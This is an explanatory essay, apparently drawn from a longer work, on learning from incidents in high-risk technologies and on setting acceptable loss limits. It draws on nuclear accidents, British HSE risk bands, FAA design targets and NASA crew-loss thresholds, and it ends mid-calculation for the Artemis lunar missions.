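# Learning from incidents in new high-risk technologies, and deciding what losses are acceptable

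## What incident learning and acceptable loss mean

Incident learning means making a technology safer by studying what goes wrong when people use it. Operators report an event, investigators look for its causes, and those who design, run and regulate the technology make changes and check whether they worked. Aviation, nuclear power and crewed spaceflight have all relied on it. Learning this way means running the technology while some of its faults are still undiscovered, and a few of those faults will cause losses before anyone finds them. An acceptable loss level is the rate or probability of loss that a decision-maker will allow in return for the technology's benefits.

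Two events at American nuclear reactors illustrate both ideas. A fault and a mistake by the operators did no serious harm at Davis-Besse in 1977, but much the same fault and the same mistake wrecked the reactor at Three Mile Island eighteen months later, in 1979.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactors at both plants. In reactors of this type, water carries heat away from the uranium fuel, and high pressure keeps that water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, part water and part steam, controls the pressure. A relief valve on top opens when pressure gets too high and should close when pressure falls. If the valve stays open, cooling water escapes through it until somebody closes a second valve, the block valve. The fuel needs water even after the reactor shuts down, because the radioactive material inside it keeps giving off heat.

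On the evening of 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was running at about 9 per cent of full power and generating no electricity. A spurious signal in a control system closed a feedwater valve, the water level in a steam generator dropped, and pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. Within about 40 seconds, the relief valve at the top of the pressuriser tank received nine signals to open and close, and then it stuck open. Pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. Emergency pumps automatically started adding water. The water level in the pressuriser was rising, which normally means that the cooling system is full. The open valve made the level an unreliable sign of this, but the operators trusted it and cut back the emergency water. About 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck, they closed the block valve, which stopped the leak, and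 the reactor escaped serious damage.

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was close to full power on 28 March 1979 when its main feedwater pump failed. Pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and again it did not close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. The emergency pumps came on as designed. The operators had been trained to hold the pressuriser at a set level, and they feared that the system was filling completely with water, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water kept escaping for more than two hours. Much of the core was uncovered, the metal cladding failed on around 90 per cent of the fuel rods, and part of the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which investigated that year, concluded that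 the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* records no deaths or injuries and a cost of US$973 million. The commission estimated the cost, including replacement power and refurbishment, at about $1 billion to $1.86 billion, or more if the plant proved beyond repair. The commission also estimated that the combined radiation dose to everyone living within 50 miles was less than 1 per cent of what the same people receive from natural sources in a year.

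Several people had seen the danger beforehand. Babcock & Wilcox and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both investigated the Davis-Besse event. More than a year before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, analyzed the misleading combination of rising water level and falling pressure and sent the results to the supplier, the regulator and the regulator's advisory committee. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. Neither the supplier nor the regulator passed these warnings on to the companies running the reactors.

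The commission's findings show that word of the Davis-Besse event left Ohio, but the useful lesson never reached Three Mile Island: operators should not cut back emergency cooling merely because the pressuriser looks full. Some later accounts place the failure elsewhere. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), for example, Davis-Besse's managers learned from the event internally and shared it with no one outside the plant. One write-up from the period filed the event under valve malfunctions, which would lead a reader at another plant to inspect the valves but leave the operators' instructions unchanged. At Three Mile Island, the emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not even state that cooling water would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve.

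The mild outcome at Davis-Besse probably made the lesson easier to dismiss. The National Academy of Engineering points out that such an event is ambiguous evidence. It reveals a weakness, but the system survived, so competent engineers can disagree about whether the same record is cause for alarm.

### Hazards, incidents and accidents

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. In both reactors the hazard was the hot, radioactive fuel, which was present every day, even when nothing went wrong.

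An incident is an unintended event that harmed safety or could have done so. The word usually covers events less serious than accidents, though some laws define it differently. A near miss is an incident that caused no serious harm but would have if one or a few things had gone differently. Davis-Besse was a near miss because it would probably have caused serious harm if the reactor had been at a higher power level and someone had taken longer to close the block valve.

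Davis-Besse was a precursor as well. A precursor is an event that completes part of a known path to an accident, so that an analyst can estimate the chance of the rest following. In an NRC programme that NRC staff date to 1979, analysts take an event such as an unplanned shutdown or a loss of power and calculate the probability that further failures would have led to core damage. Under the thresholds in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The 2020 edition gives Davis-Besse exactly one in a thousand. The engineer's much higher estimate, "perhaps probable", was for the same event in a reactor at full power.

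An accident is an unintended event that causes death, serious injury or major loss. Three Mile Island counts as an accident because of the size of the loss alone. The NRC leaves it off the list of precursors because the core was actually damaged.

Writers in the field use these terms loosely. The chemical engineers' summary applies "incident" to Three Mile Island. In *The gift of failure*, an introduction to a set of papers on event analysis, Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) use "events" for all unexpected and undesirable states of a system, harmful or harmless. The National Academy of Engineering uses "precursor" broadly, for any condition, event or sequence that leads up to an accident, which would include much that the NRC screens out.

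Exposure is the amount of use in which a loss could occur. It may be measured in flights for airlines and in miles for cars. The usual unit for power reactors is the reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. American plants had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years by the time of Three Mile Island. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island judged, from a government risk study published in the mid-1970s, that such an accident was to be expected within that many reactor-years.

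### Report, investigate, change, check

In *Research and development agenda for learning from incidents*, Margaryan, Littlejohn and Stanton (2016) describe how organisations usually try to learn from incidents. Someone reports an incident, and investigators establish its causes and recommend changes. The organisation then condenses the findings into a few "learning points" and circulates them by email, on notice boards or in revised manuals, sometimes to other companies too. Many organisations stop there. Margaryan and colleagues object that receiving information is a poor test of learning, and that the test should be whether people have changed their practice and their understanding of the system. Some companies therefore have a manager lead each team through a discussion of what a finding means for its own work.

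Carroll and Fahlbruch write that "if no one behaves differently, learning has not occurred". They add that behaviour has to change along with understanding, because people who adopt a new rule without grasping the reason for it will not know what to do when circumstances change.

Incident learning in the full sense therefore has four steps:

1. Report the event, with enough detail for others to recognise it.
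2. Investigate what happened, how and why.
3. Change the design, the procedure, the training or the rule.
4. Check that the change was made, that it works and that it has not created a new danger.

Davis-Besse handled the first steps on this list well. The plant filed its report with the regulator within two weeks, which is less common than it should be because there are many barriers to reporting. The investigations were thorough enough that at least three people identified the operators' error as the dangerous part. The process failed at the third step. No one with authority over the other plants rewrote a procedure or a training course, so there were no changes to check. Sweeping reforms came only after Three Mile Island.

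The fourth step gets the least attention. Carroll and Fahlbruch report what one contributor to their collection called the "killer question" of how anyone knows that the countermeasures are the right ones. A year without a repeat may mean that the remedy worked or, equally, that the event was rare to begin with.

### Risk and its units

Risk combines the probability of a loss with its size. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, which is convenient but can be misleading. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $100,000. A company can absorb the $1 million loss, fix the fault and carry on. It may not survive the $1 billion loss, in which case it can't learn from the incident. Anyone setting an acceptable loss level therefore needs to consider both the probability and the size of the loss.

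The probability also needs a unit. Imagine a fleet of airliners that makes a million flights a year, each lasting two hours, and suffers one crash a year that kills everyone aboard. The same record yields all of these figures:

| Unit | Risk |
|---|---|
| Per flight | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Per hour of flight | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Per year, whole fleet | 1 crash |
| Per year, passenger taking 10 flights | 1 in 100,000 |
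| Per year, pilot making 500 flights | 1 in 2,000 |

Every line is correct, and an airline, a regulator and a pilots' union could each pick a different one. If traffic doubles and nothing else changes, the risk per flight stays the same, but the fleet has two crashes a year and newspapers report that flying has become more dangerous. If the flights lengthen to eight hours and the risk per flight stays the same, the risk per hour falls by three quarters, though no one is safer on a given trip.

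The same mistake is easy to make with reactors. One accident in 400 reactor-years sounds remote to someone who lives near a single plant, but in a country with 100 reactors it means an accident every four years on average. The one-in-a-thousand figure for Davis-Besse can't be compared directly with either rate, because it is a probability per event of that kind and doesn't account for how often such events happen.

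### Why new technologies depend on it

Engineers can count the past failures of a mature technology, but a new one has hardly any record. A rocket that fails on one flight in ten would still get through its first ten flights without a loss about a third of the time, so a run of early successes is weak evidence that it is safe. Unit 2 at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for only three months when its 1979 accident happened. Incidents and near misses are more frequent than accidents, so engineers can study them before an accident happens.

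New technologies also contain combinations of conditions that nobody has tried. At Three Mile Island, the operators faced a sticking valve, an ambiguous light and a rule about water level all at once, and could have managed any one of them alone. Applicants for a reactor licence concentrated on the consequences of single failures. Operator training did the same, so it did not prepare anyone for two systems failing independently. The training simulator could not reproduce the conditions of the accident. Carroll and Fahlbruch write that an organisation can try to anticipate risks but can never list them all, and has to rely on feedback from operation for the rest.

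Standards also come late. Before 1979 the NRC focused mostly on the sudden rupture of a large pipe and gave little attention to small leaks, although the government's own risk study had found that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same result. No rule required plants to have a device to record the course of an accident. Investigators had good data from Three Mile Island because Babcock & Wilcox had installed a recorder temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed it.

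But the method is also weakest in a new field. The National Academy of Engineering warns that in an immature technology it may be impossible to define precisely which events people should report, since no one yet knows which paths lead to an accident. A narrow definition leaves out unexpected problems, while a broad one brings in so many false alarms that those problems are hard to spot. The NRC can assign a probability to a stuck valve only because it has models of how each plant fails, which took decades to build.

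There is also no agreement on what counts as success. Margaryan and colleagues ask whether the aim should be zero incidents or only steady improvement, since complex and hazardous systems may always produce some incidents, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s. If Perrow is right, people who put a new technology into service and plan to learn from its failures have already accepted some loss, even if they have not quantified it. This raises the questions of how well incident learning works and what losses the people responsible may accept while they learn.

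## Setting a limit on acceptable loss

For about two decades American nuclear regulators licensed reactors without stating how much risk they were accepting. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection" of the public without defining the phrase. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Congress that the probability of a dangerous accident should be reduced to "an acceptable minimum", but gave no number. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) recounts that no one had a method for calculating the risk of a whole reactor until the government's risk study of 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident, the President's Commission urged the NRC to state its safety objectives, and the agency began work on numerical goals.

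By then researchers and regulators had several ways to set a limit. They could infer it from the risks people already take, or ask people directly. They could fix a ceiling and press operators to stay well below it, or compare the new technology with older ones. Most limits in force today combine these approaches.

### Risks people already take

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr published *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, which tried to infer society's preferences from accident statistics. Starr assumed that society had arrived, by trial and error, at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each established activity. If so, the death rate in a familiar activity shows how much risk people will accept for its benefits. Starr measured risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure, valued the benefits in dollars, and plotted one against the other.

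Starr found that acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so that doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk in activities they chose, such as skiing, than in ones imposed on them, such as living with electricity generation. Starr also proposed judging nuclear power against conventional power stations, which caused about four deaths a year for every million kilowatts of capacity, a level society evidently tolerated.

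This approach is attractive because people's choices, made with their own money and safety at stake, reveal more than their stated opinions. But a death rate can persist without people having accepted it. Smokers in the 1940s did not know what cigarettes were doing to them, and coal miners often had no other work. There is also no past behaviour to study for a genuinely new technology, so someone has to decide which old activity it resembles.

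The thousandfold gap also depends heavily on whether risk is measured per hour or per year. Suppose skiing carries a risk of one death per million hours, and a power station imposes a thousandth of that hourly risk on its neighbours. Someone who skis for 50 hours a year runs a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000. A neighbour is exposed for all 8,760 hours of the year and runs a yearly risk of about 1 in 114,000, so the gap per year is less than sixfold.

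### Asking people

The obvious alternative is a survey, as Otway and Cohen noted when they commented on Starr's curves in *Revealed Preferences* (1975). In the best-known attempt, *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to estimate the present risk and benefit of 30 activities and technologies, and the level of risk they would find acceptable for each.

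The answers undercut Starr's main assumption. Participants saw little systematic relationship between an activity's risks and its benefits, and generally thought current risks were too high. If they were right about their own preferences, society had not settled on a balance that suited them. They accepted more risk from activities they saw as more beneficial, but benefit only partly explained how much risk they would accept. They were stricter about risks that they dreaded or that seemed unfamiliar, uncontrollable or potentially catastrophic. This helps explain why nuclear power can feel more dangerous than driving, although cars kill far more people.

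A survey can cover a technology that has no accident record, and it picks up concerns that a count of deaths leaves out. But respondents can ask for less risk without giving anything up, seventy-six members of one civic group do not represent the public, and people's estimates of risk are often wrong. Even a perfect survey would leave engineers unsure what to do with the result, since there is no agreed way to turn a high score for dread into a requirement for a valve. A person who knows the figures may still fear one accident that kills thousands more than thousands of separate fatal accidents, because they care about something besides the total. Critics who treat dread as ignorance of the figures therefore seem to dismiss it too quickly.

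### Bands of tolerable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, first published its approach for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other industries. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three bands, with these guideline boundaries for an individual's yearly risk of death:

| Yearly risk of death | How HSE regards it |
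|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | Unacceptable, whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE adds that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for some benefit and trust that someone is controlling it properly, though they may still wish it were smaller.

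In the middle band, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator must adopt a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The starting point is established good practice, which HSE expects whatever the calculated risk. The operator must also review the risk periodically, because a new technique may make a further reduction affordable. The legal duty continues below 1 in a million, though HSE would not usually ask for further reductions at that level.

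HSE justifies the lower boundary by noting that an extra yearly risk of 1 in a million is tiny beside a person's yearly risk of dying from any cause, which is about 1 in 100 averaged over a lifetime, and is comparable to the risk from mains electricity. HSE derived the upper limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and it concedes that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Even in these dangerous trades, the rate was less than a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 limit for workers, so an employer who treated that limit as a target would be running an exceptionally dangerous business.

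A low average risk can also hide a higher risk to some people. Between 1994 and 1999, gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still pursued landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because their tenants, many of them young, faced a higher risk than average and had little control over it.

The bands' main strength is that they combine principles that work badly alone. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of protection, with no other principle, pushes regulators to plan for worst cases and impose enormous costs. Weighing costs against benefits doesn't limit the risk one person may have to bear. Requiring the best available technology would, in HSE's example, force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. Under the bands, regulators apply the minimum level of protection at the top and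 weigh costs against benefits below it, with good practice throughout.

Numerical limits are also easy to misuse, because a number is easier to copy than the reasoning behind it. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, makes that complaint about how companies use HSE's figures. The later edition of the original nuclear document, now published by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, had already warned that exactly the same limits need not apply to every industry.

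### What a prevented death is worth

Deciding whether a precaution is grossly disproportionate requires comparing money with lives. Governments do this with an official value of preventing a fatality. The figure describes what people will pay for small reductions in risk, although its name suggests a price for a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, without knowing whose it would be.

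Suppose that 1,000 people at a chemical plant each face a yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000, and that a new shutdown system would halve it for the next 20 years. Each person's risk falls by 1 in 20,000 a year, so the expected number of deaths prevented is:

1,000 people × 20 years × 1/20,000 = 1

With an illustrative official value of £2 million, the system is worth buying on an ordinary cost-benefit test if it costs less than £2 million. The ALARP test gives more weight to safety by multiplying the official value by a disproportion factor. With a factor of 3, the company would have to install the system at any cost up to £6 million. It could refuse at £8 million, provided the plant already followed good practice and stayed within the upper limits.

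A second device that halved the remaining risk would prevent only half a death over the same period, and would justify spending only £3 million. The obligation therefore weakens as the plant gets safer, even though no one has declared any level of risk safe enough. The calculation also depends on the number of people exposed. If the plant had 100 workers instead of 1,000, the first device would prevent a tenth of a death and justify spending only £600,000, although each worker would gain just as much from it. This is one reason to keep an upper limit on individual risk as well.

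American nuclear regulators have used similar sums. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, tentatively proposed spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed death from cancer and $5 million to avert an early death. Three years later the NRC adopted for trial use a figure of $1,000 per person-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed. An industry group had proposed $100, which it equated with $1 million per life saved. On the same conversion, the NRC's figure comes to $10 million per life. A tenfold difference can decide whether a plant gets a safety system. The advisory committee worried that cost-benefit analysis might become the main factor in safety decisions rather than one of several.

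In *Risk Within Reason* (1990), the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi make the general case for considering the cost of reducing risks. They argue that society overreacts to some risks and nearly ignores others, giving too much weight to frontier technologies and too little to cars and diet. Money spent on a negligible risk could have prevented deaths elsewhere. This is a good argument against unlimited spending, but it works only if someone would spend the savings on safety.

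### Comparing with existing risks

The NRC settled on comparison. Its policy statement of 1986 sets two goals in words: nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives give the goals some precision:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
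- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Accidents of every kind killed roughly 1 American in 2,000 each year at the time, so the first objective works out to about 1 in 2 million a year. An earlier version of the cancer objective would have averaged the risk over everyone within 50 miles, including many people who live too far away to receive much radiation. Reducing the radius to 10 miles made the objective stricter without changing the percentage.

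Comparing a new technology with the one it replaces can give a very different answer. The advisory committee's 1980 proposal cited estimates that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little over a year's output from a large plant. For the same output from nuclear power, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths, the bottom of that range, and a goal of fewer than two. One can defend this as a clear improvement on coal, or object that coal was a poor standard and that a country choosing between nuclear and something cleaner would need a different comparison.

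Both objectives cover only deaths, so they leave out much of what a reactor accident can destroy. Three Mile Island was costly but would barely count against either one. The NRC considered a goal for land contamination but did not adopt one. A staff group argued that the loss of rivers, farmland or burial grounds, beyond their economic value, was too hard to quantify. The agency does use a separate benchmark for severe core damage, a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, that means at most one such accident a century on average.

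Starr, who by 1981 was working for the electricity industry's research institute, pointed out that protecting a company's investment may require more safety than protecting public health. Three Mile Island gives this argument some support. Starr still wanted the regulator to require remote sites and strong containment buildings, because these protect the neighbours but do little to save the plant.

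### One in a billion

Airliner designers work to a much smaller number. For each failure condition that could destroy the aircraft, the average probability should be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the figure to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British authorities reasoned as follows:

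1. Severe accidents were happening about once per million flight hours.
2. Hazards in the aircraft's systems, as opposed to weather, pilots and everything else, caused roughly a tenth of them. Systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic. Sharing the allowance equally gives each of them one in a billion per hour.

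The last step was a convenience that gives the team designing the flight controls, for example, a limit it can work to alone. Otherwise, nobody could have said whether a design met the target until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft and added up the results. But the figure of 100 is an assumption, and an aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended risk.

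The accident rate used as the starting point is uncertain too. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a rate equivalent to four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million, so a target of one per 10 million required systems to become four times safer. The FAA's version arrives at the same one-in-a-billion figure, but its target only kept systems to the share of accidents they already caused.

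The limit of one in a billion flight hours applies to each failure condition separately, so it does not mean that airliners crash only once in a billion hours. If an aircraft type's whole fleet flies 100 million hours before retirement, any one condition at the limit has about a 10 per cent chance of ever occurring. With 100 such conditions, the expected number of accidents is ten, excluding those with other causes. The FAA says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since the Concorde programme because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

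The FAA also requires more than a low estimated probability of failure. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and must show that the failure would not be catastrophic. Even an estimate of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen, so an incident in service can outweigh the calculation.

### Many deaths at once

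So far, a death has counted the same whether it occurs alone or with a thousand others, but many people think it should not. HSE has a separate limit for large accidents at major industrial sites. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. If exactly 50 people died each time, that frequency would mean one death per century on average. If the same expected loss fell on a single worker, that worker's yearly risk of death would be 1 in 100, ten times HSE's limit for individuals. If it were spread over thousands of neighbours, every one of them could be below the individual limit, so HSE wants a second test.

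The figure of 1 in 5,000 came from a political decision. In the 1970s and early 1980s, officials studied the risk to people living around the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed their reports, and after improvements to the site, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE then generalised from that judgement. Like Starr, it took a risk that society had once put up with and made it a standard for others, but here elected politicians had at least examined the risk and made a decision.

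The American advisory committee proposed a formula that raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that 100 deaths at once would count as about 250, while 100 accidents with one death each would still count as 100. The committee wanted to give designers an incentive to prevent catastrophes in particular.

Opponents of such weighting reply that each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one. A regulator with a fixed budget who pays extra to prevent deaths in large accidents will prevent fewer deaths overall. But a disaster also does damage that a death count leaves out: it can overwhelm hospitals, empty a town and turn the public against an entire industry. It may be better to estimate those further losses and count them directly, because an exponent of 1.2 includes them only as an unstated guess. Neither approach works well for a loss so large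 that no one could recover and learn from it, a problem that also arises with advanced AI.

The NRC's 1986 objectives contain no such weighting. They limit the risk to individuals near the plant, however many people live there. The agency accounts for population size in other ways, mainly by favouring sites in less populated areas.

### Consent, and who gets the benefit

A cost-benefit calculation doesn't account for who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. If a nuclear power station supplies a city 100 miles away, the city's residents get the electricity and the shareholders get the profits, but the people living near the station would get most of the radiation in an accident. There may be a large net benefit overall even though these neighbours are worse off. A ceiling on individual risk limits the danger they face but doesn't compensate them for it. Cheaper electricity, local jobs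 or direct payments might compensate them, although a payment that only poor towns would accept raises another question of fairness.

The opposite imbalance is also possible. Zeckhauser and Viscusi warn that spending on safety is likely to be extravagant when the people at risk do not share the cost. The neighbours have an incentive to demand another safety system if the city pays for it, and the city has an incentive to say that the station is already safe enough, so neither group is well placed to set the limit alone.

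Consent is the usual justification for letting some people run higher risks than others. HSE's limit for workers is ten times its limit for the public. Workers are paid and have at least some choice about the job, while people living nearby have the risk imposed on them. But taking a job is good evidence of consent to its dangers only if the worker knows what they are, has a reasonable alternative and can leave. Astronauts come closer to meeting these conditions than most people, which is part of the case for the much higher risks that NASA allows them. A miner in a town with one employer falls far short of them. With a new technology, no one has measured the risk properly, so even the best-informed volunteers don't know how much risk they are accepting.

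Requiring consent from everyone affected would not work either, because any one resident could veto a power line or a hospital. Societies instead rely on elected governments and public hearings, but this brings back the original difficulty, since a majority that benefits can outvote a minority that bears the risk. The best argument for a fixed ceiling is that it protects people who would lose such a vote. Future generations have no vote, and HSE admits there is no agreed way to weigh the fear of harming them irreversibly.

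### Whether any risk is acceptable in itself

Fischhoff and several co-authors raised a more basic objection in a 1981 book, *Acceptable Risk*. They argued that people accept options, each with its risks, costs and benefits, rather than risks in isolation. A drug that kills 1 patient in 10,000 is a bad treatment for a headache but an excellent one for a cancer that would otherwise kill half the patients. If a second cancer drug works just as well and kills 1 in 100,000, the first is no longer a reasonable choice, though its risk has not changed. On this view, no one can say what level of risk is acceptable without knowing the alternatives.

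Regulators already consider the alternatives when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. Under the ALARP principle, an operator must reduce even a risk below the upper limit if it can do so at reasonable cost, so it must choose a safer alternative that costs no more. HSE advises against significant new housing near a chemical plant where a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, which is a tenth of the level at which it would call an existing risk to the public unacceptable. The limit for new housing can be stricter because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs less than rebuilding a chemical plant.

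They keep the numbers partly for practical reasons. Designers need a target before the design exists, and regulators seldom see every option that a company could have chosen. In 1979 the American advisory committee acknowledged that decisions would often depend on engineering judgement, but thought that numerical goals would provide a yardstick for it. A published limit also makes it harder for officials to decide, case by case, that the benefits of a project they favour justify its dangers. These are good reasons to set a limit, but they give little support for assuming that any loss below it is acceptable.

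The NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, and it licenses individual plants based on whether they comply with those regulations. In 1990 it decided not to make the goals licensing requirements, because the calculated risk of a reactor was still too uncertain to compare with a limit when licensing a plant.

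## Loss limits for crewed missions

NASA made a calculated probability of loss a condition for approving a vehicle, a step the NRC had declined to take. Under NASA's Commercial Crew Program, Boeing and SpaceX build capsules to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA limits the probability of "loss of crew", which means the death or permanently disabling injury of one or more crew members on a mission. NASA officials told GAO, Congress's auditor, that the agency had never used this measure as a safety threshold before (*NASA Commercial Crew Program*, 2018).

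### Flights to the space station

Both companies' contracts set the limit at 1 in 270. SpaceNews reported that this covers a whole 210-day mission, including launch and re-entry. NASA also set separate limits for ascent and entry, the two most violent parts of the flight. Ed Mango, who then managed the programme, said each was 1 in 500 (Boing Boing, 2011). NASA set these limits because it did not want a company with a very safe rocket to economise on protection during the descent.

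A capsule cannot use its full allowances for both ascent and entry, because two risks of 1 in 500 add up to about 1 in 250, which exceeds the overall limit of 1 in 270 even without the dangers in orbit. If the designers reduced the risks of ascent and entry to 1 in 1,000 each, about 1 in 590 would remain for seven months in space. Mango said that micrometeoroids and orbital debris largely determined the overall figure, because the docked capsule's heat shield is exposed to them throughout.

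The calculated risk therefore depends heavily on how analysts model debris. NASA updated its debris model in 2014, after setting the limit, and the new version made the limit harder to meet. Inspecting the docked capsule with the station's cameras made it easier, if the analysts took credit for the inspections. Different parts of NASA made different choices, and GAO found four combinations in use for the same missions:

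| Who applied the limit | Limit | Debris model | Credit for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | New | Yes |
| Programme's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | New | No |
| Programme office | 1 in 270 | Old | No |
| Contracting officer | 1 in 270 | New for SpaceX, old for Boeing | No |

The 1 in 200 limit came from a programme update after NASA had signed the first contracts. It looks more lenient than 1 in 270, but the safety officer calculated it with the harsher debris model, so the two limits may be about equally hard to meet. The amount of risk NASA was accepting depended on which office presented the result. GAO pointed out that a capsule could fail the programme's test and pass the agency's. Boeing's capsule could also pass the programme's test and fail the agency's, because the programme would use the old debris model and the agency would use the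 new one.

According to GAO's follow-up, NASA recorded in August 2019 that Boeing had met the limit in its contract, and in March 2020 that SpaceX had met its own. If the contracting officer's 2018 description still applied, the two companies met their limits under different debris models.

The limit led both companies to add debris shielding to lower their estimated risk. The programme's manager thought the limit was most useful as a design tool. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA from outside, warned against treating the figure as an absolute measure of operational risk. But if a vehicle breached the threshold, the 2011 memorandum that set it at 1 in 150 required a review of whether to terminate the whole programme. Cancelling a programme over a result that a new debris model could reverse would be hard to defend, though a limit with no consequences would give the companies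 little reason to add shielding.

### Thresholds, goals and waivers

NASA's safety threshold is the highest probability of loss it allows when a system enters service. Its safety goal is the lower probability it wants for repeated missions, once flights have exposed the early faults and engineers have fixed them. NASA sets both because the first version of a design usually carries more risk than anyone would accept for long, according to *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014). A programme that has not reached its goal must keep paying for safety upgrades.

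NASA's rules set no deadline for reducing risk from the threshold to the goal. An airliner that enters service with a fault may make thousands of flights in its first year, and each is a chance to find the fault. A lunar lander may fly only once a year, so its programme could end with the risk still close to the threshold.

NASA also wants its systems to be "as safe as reasonably practicable", even when they already meet the threshold. This is a version of the British ALARP rule that counts schedule and performance as well as cost. The threshold applies to the actual risk, including failures missing from the calculation, so Dezfuli and colleagues propose reserving part of the allowance for these. If NASA reserved half of a 1 in 150 threshold for unknown and underappreciated risks, the calculated risk could be no higher than 1 in 300. Reconstructions of the Shuttle's early risk suggest that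 the reserve for a new vehicle should be large.

NASA's policy requires every human spaceflight programme to have a threshold. The agency's safety office set out the threshold for station flights in a memorandum to NASA's Administrator. In the scheme Dezfuli and colleagues describe, the programme then works out a stricter limit for the company's calculations, and the company has to show that its vehicle meets that limit. The programme has to defend its choice of limit, so the company does not judge whether its own target is strict enough.

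If a vehicle cannot meet the limit, the problem goes to senior managers, who can revise the limit if changes to the organisation or the programme justify a smaller reserve for unknown risks. For the company, this has much the same effect as a waiver. NASA also grants formal waivers of other safety requirements. It normally requires that a crew be able to fly the spacecraft manually, but it exempted SpaceX's Crew Dragon, whose cargo version had already flown for years.

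Exceptions like these need a reviewer with no stake in the schedule. In 2018 GAO found that the Commercial Crew Program's chief safety officer was also its safety manager, so the same person would endorse the vehicles both for the programme and as its independent overseer. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the Shuttle Columbia had told NASA to keep such roles separate.

### Landing on the Moon

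The limits for Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, are far looser. They appear in a March 2026 audit by NASA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog. For the first two landings, the threshold is about 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole trip from launch to splashdown, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*.

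These two figures imply a third, for everything except lunar operations:

1. The crew must have at least a 29 in 30 chance of surviving the whole mission, or 96.67 per cent.
2. Lunar operations at their limit leave a 39 in 40 chance, or 97.5 per cent.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives 99.15 per cent for the other phases, a risk of about 1 in 117.

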